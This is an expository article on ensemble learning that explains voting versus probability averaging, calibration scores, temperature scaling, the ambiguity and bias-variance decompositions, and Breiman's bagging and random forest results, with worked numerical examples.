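# Ensembles for reliable predictions: bagging, boosting, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation, and what carries over to language models

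## What is an ensemble, and how is the reliability of its predictions measured?

An ensemble is a set of predictors, called its members, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. People build ensembles in the hope that the combined prediction will contain fewer errors, and that agreement or disagreement among the members will give some idea of how far to trust it. Physicists at CERN used ensembles of decision trees in the statistical analysis that led them to the Higgs boson, and Microsoft's Kinect used them to detect body poses (Louppe, 2014, *Understanding Random Forests*).

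A classifier is a function that takes an input (a photograph, a patient's measurements) and returns one label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm produces the classifier from training data, which are inputs that already have their correct labels. Test data are other labelled inputs not used in training. Only the test data give a fair error rate, because most algorithms work by reducing the error on the training data. Louppe warns that the error rate on the training data is usually far too optimistic. A common rule of thumb is to keep 30% of the examples for testing.

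Two kinds of classifier make up most of the ensembles in the literature. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions about the input ("is the blood pressure below 90?"). Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a label, or the share of training examples of each label that ended up there. A neural network is a long chain of adjustable arithmetic operations that ends in one number per label, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K into positive probabilities that sum to one:

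pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's prediction is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

### Averaging and voting

The two usual ways to combine the predictions of an ensemble's members, majority voting and averaging their probabilities, can give opposite answers. Suppose three networks classify the same photograph as "fox" or "dog", and their probabilities for "fox" are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45. A majority vote gives "dog", because two of the three networks pick that label. Averaging gives "fox", with a probability of (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.60.

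Voting ignores how strongly each member leaned, so a 0.45 counts exactly as much against "fox" as a 0.05 would. Averaging keeps that information. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) gives this as the main attraction of the averaging rule: a member's support for the correct label counts even when the member ranked that label second. However, one member near certainty can outweigh two that lean only slightly the other way. This helps if its 0.95 is justified and hurts if it outputs 0.95 for nearly everything. Averaging therefore depends on the probabilities being accurate, which is one reason to measure whether they are.

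Strictly, a majority is more than half the votes, and the label with the most votes may have only a plurality. Researchers often drop the distinction. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), for instance, defines the majority vote as the label that members choose most often. Voting and averaging probabilities are sometimes equivalent. If decision trees keep splitting until every leaf contains a single label, their probabilities are all 0 or 1, so averaging them just counts votes.

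Another option is to average the logits and then apply softmax. For the three networks above, this gives "fox" a probability of about 0.69, compared with 0.60 from averaging the probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that this choice changes both the confidence and the calibration of the ensemble, so it is worth checking which average an experiment used.

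### What "reliable" can mean

An engineer who asks for a more reliable classifier may want fewer errors, more stability, or better calibration. A stable classifier gives the same answer when the training data change slightly, when the photograph moves by a few pixels, or when the same question is asked twice. A calibrated classifier's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

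A learner can be stable when its training data changes and still be inaccurate. Louppe illustrates this with polynomials fitted to random samples from a noisy cosine curve. Polynomials of degree 1 (straight lines) came out almost identical from one sample to the next, but all of them missed the shape of the curve. Polynomials of degree 15 ran through nearly every training point, and a small change in the sample produced a very different fit. A training procedure that behaves like the degree-15 fit is called an unstable learner.

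The same separation shows up in work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0. One that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. (They also track a property that none of the scores below captures, namely how much damage a failure does.)

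### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. It doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so researchers also use scores that do. Three of these recur throughout the literature and are defined below for N test examples and K possible labels.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL, also called log-loss) looks only at pᵢ, the probability on the label that proved correct for example i:

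NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

The Brier score is a squared error. With yᵢₖ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

(Some authors leave out the division by K, which doubles the score when there are two labels. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the score, so that higher is better.)

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the share of correct predictions, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b), and it weights the gap by the number n(b) of predictions there:

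ECE = Σ_b (n(b)/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Lower is better for all three. To see how they differ, suppose there are ten test photographs, five of foxes and five of dogs. Network A labels four of the five foxes and four of the five dogs correctly, with a confidence of 0.9 in every prediction. Network B predicts the same labels with a confidence of 0.8. Model C ignores the photograph and always assigns 0.5 to each label, with ties counted as "fox".

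| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (confidence 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Network B (confidence 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Model C (always 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Model C is useless, and its calibration error is perfect. Half the photographs show foxes, its output is one half, and the two agree.

NLL and the Brier score do not have this flaw because they are proper scoring rules, which means that the forecast equal to the true probability gets the best score on average. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected NLL of a forecast (s₁, s₂, s₃) is then −(0.8 ln s₁ + 0.2 ln s₂), which is lowest when the forecast is exactly 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Exaggerating to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected score from 0.500 to 0.545, the same values as for networks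 B and A. With two labels, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the true probability and p is the forecast. The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Forecasters have long split the average Brier score into parts. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives it as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels are, so it is 0.25 for every model here. Resolution is higher when forecasts separate the foxes from the dogs, and it is 0.09 for both networks and 0 for model C. "Reliability" here means the calibration penalty, which is 0.01 for network A and 0 for the other two models. The Brier scores are therefore 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25, as in the table. ECE is meant to measure only the calibration penalty, so it misses differences in resolution.

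The loophole is worse on finite test sets, where a model that always outputs the base rate (the overall frequency of the label) can get a better calibration score than a model that outputs the true probabilities. When the true probabilities vary, the second model's examples are spread over many bins, and chance creates a gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The base-rate model puts every example in one bin, where the random errors largely cancel. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every previously known calibration measure has this problem, including those that don't use bins.

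Choosing a model by expected calibration error (ECE) alone can favor a much less accurate one. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that condense a tree ensemble into a short list of readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE, DFT, had an average stated probability of 0.7229 and an accuracy of 0.7166, but its Brier score and log-loss were much worse than those of its rivals. The paper's own method was more accurate (0.8605) but somewhat overconfident, with an average stated probability of 0.9096.

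No single metric is enough, though. NLL has no upper limit, so one example with a probability of 0.001 on the correct label adds 6.9 to the sum, and Ovadia and colleagues caution that it can over-emphasise such extremes. They criticise the Brier score for the opposite problem, that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. ECE depends on the number and placement of the bins, which makes comparisons across papers less reliable.

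Network B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 0.8 for all ten photographs, so the score can't be used to tell which two labels are wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is whether a score separates successes from failures. Someone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs discrimination.

### Temperature scaling

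Network A's only fault relative to network B is that its confidence is too high across the board, and a very cheap repair exists for that. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the logits by a positive T never changes which one is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. With T of about 1.58, network A becomes network B.

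The method owes its popularity to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a small five-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep one was more accurate, and its confidence ran well above its accuracy. The training curves suggested why. Once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by raising its confidence. In one stretch of training the error on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same photographs got worse. (The diagnosis is from 2017. Gillis and Trappenberg note that more recent networks are often better calibrated to begin with.)

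To choose T, one finds the value that minimises the NLL on a held-out set of labelled examples. On the 110-layer network this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a whole matrix, needs about ten thousand parameters for 100 categories. It overfitted the held-out set and raised the ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, have since proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted label. They also warn that if the held-out set contains no mistakes, the fit drives T towards zero and confidence towards 100%. In a small set, the lack of mistakes is probably due to chance. A simple safeguard is to require T to be at least 1.

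In language models, the same formula usually serves a different purpose. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the user sets T by hand, without labelled data, to control how random the generated text is. So "temperature" in a paper on language models may mean either a correction to the model's confidence or a sampling setting. Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that a higher temperature always makes the text more diverse, so raising it may not be a reliable way to get varied ensemble members.

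### Shifted data and shared mistakes

A score applies only to the data it was computed on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish inputs that have changed but keep their labels, such as a rotated digit or a blurred photograph, from inputs that belong to none of the known labels, such as pictures of house numbers given to a network that sorts animals and vehicles. A temperature chosen on the original data may not suit the shifted data.

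Extra ensemble members can correct a wrong label, which temperature scaling cannot do, provided that their errors fall on different inputs. Suppose three networks each mislabel two photographs out of ten. If their errors fall on six different photographs, a majority vote gets all ten right. If all three give the same wrong labels to the same two photographs, the vote is unanimous and wrong on both. Diversity is the degree to which members' predictions differ on the same input, and error correlation is their tendency to be wrong on the same inputs. The simplest measure of diversity is the share of inputs on which two members choose different labels, but as Gillis and Trappenberg observe, it counts every disagreement alike, whether or not it helps the ensemble. With decision trees, neural networks or answers sampled from one language model, we need to know when extra predictions add information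 and when they repeat the same mistake.

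## Why does combining models reduce error, and what limits the gain?

Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used cross-validation (testing on examples held out from training) to tune neural networks for classification, then reduced the remaining error by combining several similar networks. The arithmetic of voting, which is much older than neural networks, explains why this can work.

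Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three members are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four members out of five. With p = 0.7 the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority of five voters who are each right 70% of the time is right 83.7% of the time. With p = 0.4 the sum is 0.317, so the vote is less accurate than a single voter. Both effects grow with the number of voters. With 25 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when p = 0.7 and about 15% of the time when p = 0.4. *When are ensembles really effective?* traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which covers jurors who decide independently and are each right more than half the time.

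The threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. If there are four labels, and members who are wrong spread their votes evenly over the three wrong labels, then five members that are each right 40% of the time reach about 51% by taking the most common answer and breaking ties at random. Members can be wrong more than half the time and still make a useful ensemble, as long as they don't agree on a wrong answer.

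Independence is the assumption that usually fails. Members that learned the same task from similar data tend to find the same inputs hard. Take five members who each answer seven out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and change only which questions they miss:

| Where the mistakes fall | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| All five members miss the same three questions | 70% |
| No question has more than two members wrong | 100% |
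| Five questions have three members wrong, and the other five have none | 50% |
| Independent mistakes (average over many questions) | 83.7% |

The members are 70% accurate in every row. In the first row they all make the same errors, so voting adds nothing. In the third row, the members' fifteen mistakes do the most damage possible because they fall on five questions, with just enough on each to make the majority wrong.

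That damage is limited. A majority vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half the members are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the members' average. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces this bound to work from 1998. A large ensemble can come arbitrarily close to the bound if slightly more than half its members miss the same inputs and the rest are perfect. Such cases are rare in practice, so the bound is a poor predictor of a real ensemble's error.

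### Averaging correlated predictions

Averages are easier to analyse than votes. Suppose M members each predict a number. Each prediction has variance σ² (its average squared distance from its own mean), and any two predictions have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are M variances of σ² and M(M−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

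Var(average) = [Mσ² + M(M−1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/M

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5 and M = 10, the variance is 0.5σ² + 0.05σ² = 0.55σ². Ten independent members would reach 0.1σ², and even two would reach 0.5σ². Increasing M to 100 lowers the correlated ensemble's variance only to 0.505σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ².

Lower correlation between members usually helps a vote, but pairwise correlation alone does not determine the result. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies the variance formula above to votes, counting each member as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It derives an upper bound on the vote's error that rises with ρ, and concludes that lowering the correlation improves the vote's accuracy. The bound is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the error can be far below the bound.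 For five independent members, each right 70% of the time, the bound allows an error of up to 51%, while the true figure is 16%. In the table above, the members' mistakes have a correlation of 1 in the first row and about 0.29 on average in the third, yet the third row has the worse vote.

Variance is also only part of a model's error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, start from a result that Geman and colleagues published in 1992, the bias-variance decomposition. Imagine training the same kind of model on many different random training sets, and let q° be its average prediction for one input. Then, for squared error:

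expected error = noise + (q° − y\*)² + E[(q − q°)²]

Here q is the prediction from one training set, y\* is the best possible prediction, and E is the average over training sets. The noise is randomness in the label that no model could predict. The middle term is the bias, the error that remains in the average prediction. The last term is the variance. Louppe fitted straight lines and degree-15 polynomials to samples from a cosine curve. The lines had high bias and low variance, and the polynomials had high variance.

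An average of a hundred straight lines is still a straight line. In general, averaging models of the same kind leaves q° where it was, so it cannot touch the bias. Putting the two results together gives, for M members of one kind:

expected error = noise + bias + ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/M

Adding members therefore reduces the error very little once the last term is small, even if the error is still large. Wood and colleagues measured this on a dataset of Californian house prices using bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training data. An ensemble of thirty fully grown decision trees had a squared error of 0.30, and about 0.28 of that was bias (their bias estimate includes the noise). Thousands more trees of the same kind could have removed only about 0.02.

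Combining different kinds of model can reduce bias. If one kind predicts 3 too high on average and another 2 too low, their average is 0.5 too high. Wood and colleagues prove that, when the combining rule suits the loss, an ensemble's bias is the average bias of its members minus a term that measures how much the average predictions of the different kinds differ. The term is zero if all members are of one kind.

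### The ambiguity decomposition

The formulas so far describe averages over many imagined training sets. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds for one ensemble on one input. Let the members predict q₁ … q_M, let q̄ be their average, and let y be the correct value. Write each member's error as a sum of two parts:

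qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(q̄ − y) times the average of (qᵢ − q̄), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby called this variance the ambiguity. It can't be negative, so on any input the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the members' average, and it is lower wherever the members disagree. The identity also holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one.

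For example, the three networks from the previous section gave "fox" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45, which average 0.60. If the photograph shows a fox, their squared errors are 0.0025, 0.36 and 0.3025, which average 0.222. Subtracting the ambiguity of 0.062 gives the ensemble's squared error, 0.16, which equals (0.60 − 1)². If the photograph shows a dog, the average squared error is 0.422, the ambiguity is still 0.062, and the ensemble's squared error is 0.36.

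The ambiguity is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't contain y, so computing it doesn't require labels. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose which examples to label. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave, and at each step they drew 800 random inputs and labelled the one with the highest ambiguity. This gave a lower error than adding random examples, and the error varied less between runs.

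Rearranging the identity shows that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the members are right, because five networks that make the same wrong prediction have an ambiguity of zero.

The decomposition applies directly to the Brier score, which is an average of squared errors. The ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average Brier score minus the variance of their probabilities, averaged over events. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives this result for forecasts of yes-or-no events. People who build forecasting ensembles often care about the log score as well, which requires one more idea.

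The log score is NLL under another name, and the curve of −ln p is convex, which means that it sags below any straight line drawn between two of its points. With pᵢ as member i's probability for the correct label, Jensen's inequality then gives

−ln( (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ ) ≤ (1/M) Σᵢ (−ln pᵢ)

The left side is the loss after averaging the probabilities, and the right side is the average member's loss. So averaging probabilities can't do worse than the average member on NLL either. However, the size of the gain now depends on which label is correct, as the same three networks show:

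| | If the photograph shows a fox | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Average member's NLL | 0.589 | 1.368 |
| NLL after averaging probabilities | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| NLL after averaging logits | 0.378 | 1.157 |

In the example, averaging the logits lowers the loss by 0.211 in both columns. Averaging the probabilities lowers it by 0.078 when the confident network is right and by 0.452 when it is wrong, so neither rule is better in every case. Wood and colleagues explain the difference by showing that each loss in a broad family, the Bregman divergences, has its own matching rule for combining predictions. With that rule, the gain exactly equals a measure of disagreement that does not depend on the labels. The matching rule is the plain average for squared error and the average of the logits for NLL. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* therefore slightly overstates the result when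 it extends the exact identity to the log score without changing how it combines the forecasts.

### Better than the average member, not the best

All of these guarantees compare the ensemble with its average member. They don't ensure that it beats its best member, which is usually what someone choosing a model to deploy wants to know. Suppose three models have Brier scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Their average is 0.20, so the ensemble beats the best of them only if the ambiguity (the members' disagreement) is more than 0.10. In general, the ambiguity has to exceed the gap between the average member and the best one. A weak member adds to both, so it helps only if it adds more to the ambiguity.

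Krogh and Vedelsby's answer was to weight the members. At the best possible weights, every member with nonzero weight has the same value of error minus ambiguity. A member can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight is zero. Ideal weights can never make an ensemble worse than its best member, since one option is to put all the weight on that member. Estimating the weights, however, requires held-out data to measure each member's error.

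A majority vote can be less accurate than every one of its members, as the third row of the first table shows. Accuracy corresponds to the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any combining rule, the gain on this loss depends on the correct labels as well as on how much the members disagree.

Brown and Kuncheva had already explained this in 2010 with the terms "good" and "bad" diversity. On a two-label question, dissent is good when the majority is right, because the vote cancels the dissenters' mistakes, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the vote discards their correct answers. The vote's accuracy equals the members' average accuracy, plus good dissents as a share of all votes, minus bad dissents as a share of all votes. In the second row of the first table, good dissents make up 30% of all votes, so the members average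 70% and the vote reaches 100%. In the third row, bad dissents make up 20%, which lowers the vote's accuracy to 50%.

The effect of adding members also depends on the loss. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that, for a convex loss such as the Brier score or NLL, expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows, provided that the members are interchangeable draws from the same training process. Classification error isn't convex, and its behavior depends on the input. Beyond some size, adding members keeps improving the prediction if a very large ensemble would settle on the correct label, and keeps making it worse if it would settle on a wrong one. The second case includes the voters who are each right 40% of the time, whose majority-vote accuracy fell from 31.7% with five members to about 15% with 25.

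An ensemble of language models often fails to beat its best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 9.98% of the three-model ensembles it tested.

### How much diversity is worth having

If disagreement lowers the loss, it seems to follow that one should train the members to disagree as much as possible. The decomposition that Wood and colleagues prove shows what is wrong with this:

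expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

This decomposition leaves out the noise. Diversity here is the ambiguity averaged over training sets. Increasing it always lowers the loss if the average bias and average variance stay fixed, but most ways of increasing it also change them. For example, an inaccurate member adds diversity by disagreeing with the others, but it also raises the average bias or variance. If the members are all of one kind, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so at most it cancels the variance and leaves the bias.

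Their experiments show both situations. When they added trees to a bagged ensemble, the average bias and variance stayed constant, and diversity accounted for the whole improvement. On images of handwritten digits, ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units) were much more diverse than ensembles of larger ones (100 hidden units), but the ensembles of larger networks still had lower loss because each network was much better by itself. The squared correlation between diversity and the gain in accuracy over the average member was above 0.99 across ensemble sizes, but it fell to about 0.59 when they fixed the size at ten and varied the depth of the trees. A diversity score is therefore a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of member, which is where it would be most useful.

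*When are ensembles really effective?* cites 2022 work by Abe and colleagues, who found that deep ensembles (neural networks of the same design, trained separately, whose predictions are averaged) gain little from training that encourages diversity.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) rewrites the three-part formula in terms of information. With the training data fixed, diversity becomes the mutual information between the predicted label and the identity of the member that predicted it, which is how much you learn about the label from knowing which member predicted it. The paper uses this example to argue that no such quantity is intrinsically a measure of diversity, ignorance or chance. If that is right, disagreement between members doesn't by itself measure what the ensemble doesn't know.

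For majority votes, where Wood and colleagues' formula doesn't apply, Theisen and colleagues developed a different test in *When are ensembles really effective?* They begin with a condition called competence, which rules out cases like the third row of the first table. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to ½, the share of members that are wrong falls between t and ½ on at least as many inputs as it falls between ½ and 1 − t. Roughly, the vote must be narrowly right at least as often as it is narrowly wrong. They prove that the majority vote of a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member. On test data, the condition held for nearly all the ensembles they tried, with small violations on two of seven text-classification tasks.

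They then ask how much better the vote will be. Their disagreement-error ratio is the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the average member's error rate. For a competent ensemble and two labels, they prove that

ratio ≥ share of errors that voting removes ≥ ratio − 1

For the five independent voters at 70%, two random draws (which may pick the same voter twice) disagree 33.6% of the time. The ratio of disagreement to error is 0.336 / 0.30 = 1.12, so voting must remove at least 12% of the errors, and it removes 46%. The upper limit is more useful for accurate models. If the members are wrong on 5% of inputs and disagree on 2%, the ratio is 0.4, and majority voting cannot bring the error below 3%. With ten labels, the lower limit is weaker and guarantees a gain only when the ratio is above about 1.44.

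The correlation between the ratio and the actual gain was at least 0.96 in six of eight experimental settings and about 0.8 in the other two. The slope of the line relating them varied with the type of model, which the theory doesn't explain.

The ratio depended on whether the members fitted their training data perfectly. For classifiers built on random features and for image networks, voting helped most near the size at which a model first reaches zero training error. Past that point, the ratio dropped below 1 and the gain shrank. Theisen and colleagues also tested 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, each pretrained from its own random start and then fine-tuned on small text datasets. The ratio was below 1 on all seven tasks, and voting helped little.

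Random forests, which are ensembles of randomised decision trees, were the exception. A tree stops growing once every leaf contains a single label, so it can't grow past the point of perfect fit as a neural network can. In the experiments, the ratio rose until the trees fitted their training data perfectly, then stayed at its peak even when the limit on tree size was raised further.

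## What does bagging do, and what did random forests add?

Averaging pays off when the models differ, but a researcher usually has only one training set to learn from. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", gets around this by resampling it. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, gave the procedure for a training set of n examples:

1. Draw n examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The result is a bootstrap sample, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.
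2. Train one model on this sample.
3. Repeat until there are B models. Breiman used 50 for classification and 25 for predicting numbers.
4. For a new input, average the models' predictions if they are numbers. If they are labels, take the one with the most votes.

### The examples that each sample misses

Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 0.349 for ten examples and 0.366 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples. Breiman also tried samples twice as large, which miss only about 14%, but accuracy did not improve.

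The missed examples can be used for testing without setting aside any data. For each training example, only the models whose samples missed it vote, and the out-of-bag error is the share of examples where the winning label is wrong. With 100 models, about 37 vote on each example, so the estimate usually overstates the full ensemble's error a little until the ensemble is large enough that extra models make no difference. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) cites his own earlier experiments, in which the out-of-bag error was as accurate as an estimate from a separate test set as large as the training set.

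### What Breiman measured

For most data sets, Breiman held out a random 10% for testing, compared one decision tree with 50 bagged trees, and averaged the error over 100 random splits. He then did the same with 100 bootstrap samples for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example.

| Test error (%) | One tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
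|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated) | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 11.2 | 7.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

No classifier can get below 14% error on the waveform data, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error. Most of that gain came from the first few trees. The error was 21.8% with ten trees, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with both 50 and 100. On five data sets with numerical targets, bagging reduced the squared error by 21% to 46%.

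Two of Breiman's other results need some care. The largest relative gain, a 77% drop in error on data from the Space Shuttle, was a change from nine mistakes to two among 14,500 test examples. In the heart-attack data, Breiman balanced the classes by including nine copies of each of the 77 patients who died, and split the data afterwards. Copies of one patient could then land in both the training and the test set, which probably makes the error rates (4.9% for one tree, 2.8% for bagged trees) too low. The out-of-bag error has the same weakness, because a bootstrap sample that misses one copy nearly always contains another.

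Nearest neighbour did not change at all, and the 63.2% figure explains why. A vote can change an input's label only if its nearest training example is missing from at least half the samples. Each sample misses that example with probability 0.368, so with 100 samples this happens well under 1% of the time. Breiman concluded that bagging helps unstable learners, among which he counted trees, neural networks and regressions that select their own variables. (For large neural networks, bootstrapping has since tended not to help, as the section on deep ensembles explains.)

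### Why it works, and when it does harm

Breiman attributed bagging's benefit to averaging, which reduces the variance part of the squared error, and he gave a similar argument for classification. Suppose that 90% of cases resembling a given input have label 1 and the rest have label 2, and that a tree trained on a random training set predicts label 1 for that input 60% of the time. One tree is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote over trees trained on many such sets always gives label 1 and is right 90% of the time. But bagging can make a poor classifier worse. If the trees predict label 1 only 40% of the time, the vote always gives label 2, and accuracy drops from 42% to 10%.

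These arguments assume a fresh training set for each model, but bagging only resamples a single one. Each model therefore sees fewer distinct examples, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. A stable learner has little variance to remove, so this loss outweighs the gain. Breiman showed this with simulated regressions on 60 examples and up to 30 variables. Bagging lowered the error when the regression selected a few variables out of many candidates, unless a few variables were already enough for a nearly optimal fit. It raised the error when the regression included nearly all the variables. A bootstrap sample of 60 contains about 38 distinct examples, which is not many for estimating 30 coefficients.

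Bagging also raises the variance in this case. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that is linear in the outcomes, if the model is correct and the noise is uncorrelated and has constant variance. An average of regressions on bootstrap samples is also unbiased and linear in the outcomes, so its variance can't be lower.

Bühlmann and Yu (2002) focused on how bagging smooths predictions, according to *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024). A tree turns a number into a yes-or-no answer at a sharp cut-off, and the cut-off moves when the data change. Suppose five bootstrap samples put a blood-pressure cut-off at 84, 88, 90, 91 and 97. A patient at 89 is below three of the five, so the average answer is 0.6. At 87 it is 0.8, and at 92 it is 0.2. The average falls gradually where a single tree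 jumps from 1 to 0, so a small change in the data has less effect on patients near the cut-off. Bühlmann and Yu proved that this lowers the variance, in large samples, for some rules of this kind, so their account is a more specific version of the variance explanation.

Grandvalet (2004) disagreed more sharply. In simple examples, he found that bagging's benefit need not depend on the learner's variance, and that bagging need not reduce variance at all. He proposed instead that bagging evens out the influence of individual training points. For example, if a learner predicts 10 when a certain outlier is in its data and 0 when it isn't, the bagged prediction is about 6.3, because the outlier appears in 63.2% of bootstrap samples. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, explain that bagging therefore helps if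 the influential points are misleading, as outliers often are. If they are the most informative points, bagging reduces their influence too, and can increase the variance. It also does little against a cluster of influential points, because a bootstrap sample leaves out k particular examples with probability of only about e⁻ᵏ, which is 0.7% for five.

Bagging can also introduce bias. Edelhertz and colleagues report a 2006 result by Buja and Stuetzle on U-statistics, which are estimates that average a function over every small group of data points. Bagging always increased their bias, and it often but not always reduced their variance. For example, the sample variance is a U-statistic because it equals the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2 over all pairs of different points. A bootstrap sample sometimes pairs a point with its own copy, which contributes zero, so the bagged estimate is on average (n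 − 1)/n times the original. With ten points, bagging makes this unbiased estimate 10% too low on average but reduces its variance by 19%.

### Random forests

Bagged trees often resemble one another. If one variable separates the labels much better than the rest, almost every tree splits on it first. The trees' errors are then correlated, and averaging more trees cannot remove the shared part.

Breiman's remedy in 2001 was the random forest. Each tree still gets its own bootstrap sample, but at every node the algorithm picks F of the M input variables at random and chooses the best split using only those F. The trees grow to full size without pruning. Breiman tried F = 1 and the largest integer below log₂M + 1 (6 for 60 variables), and chose between them by out-of-bag error.

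Random forests had lower error than Breiman's 1996 bagged trees on images of letters (3.5%, down from 6.4%), satellite images (8.6%, down from 10.3%) and the glass data (20.6%, down from 23.6%). On the diabetes data the error was about the same (24.2% for forests and 23.9% for bagged trees). Some of the gain may have come from other differences, since the forests had at least 100 unpruned trees and the bagged ensembles had 50 pruned ones. The forests also beat AdaBoost, the boosting method described in the next section, on 12 of 19 data sets. On postal-code digits, a forest with F = 1 took four minutes to train, while AdaBoost took almost three hours.

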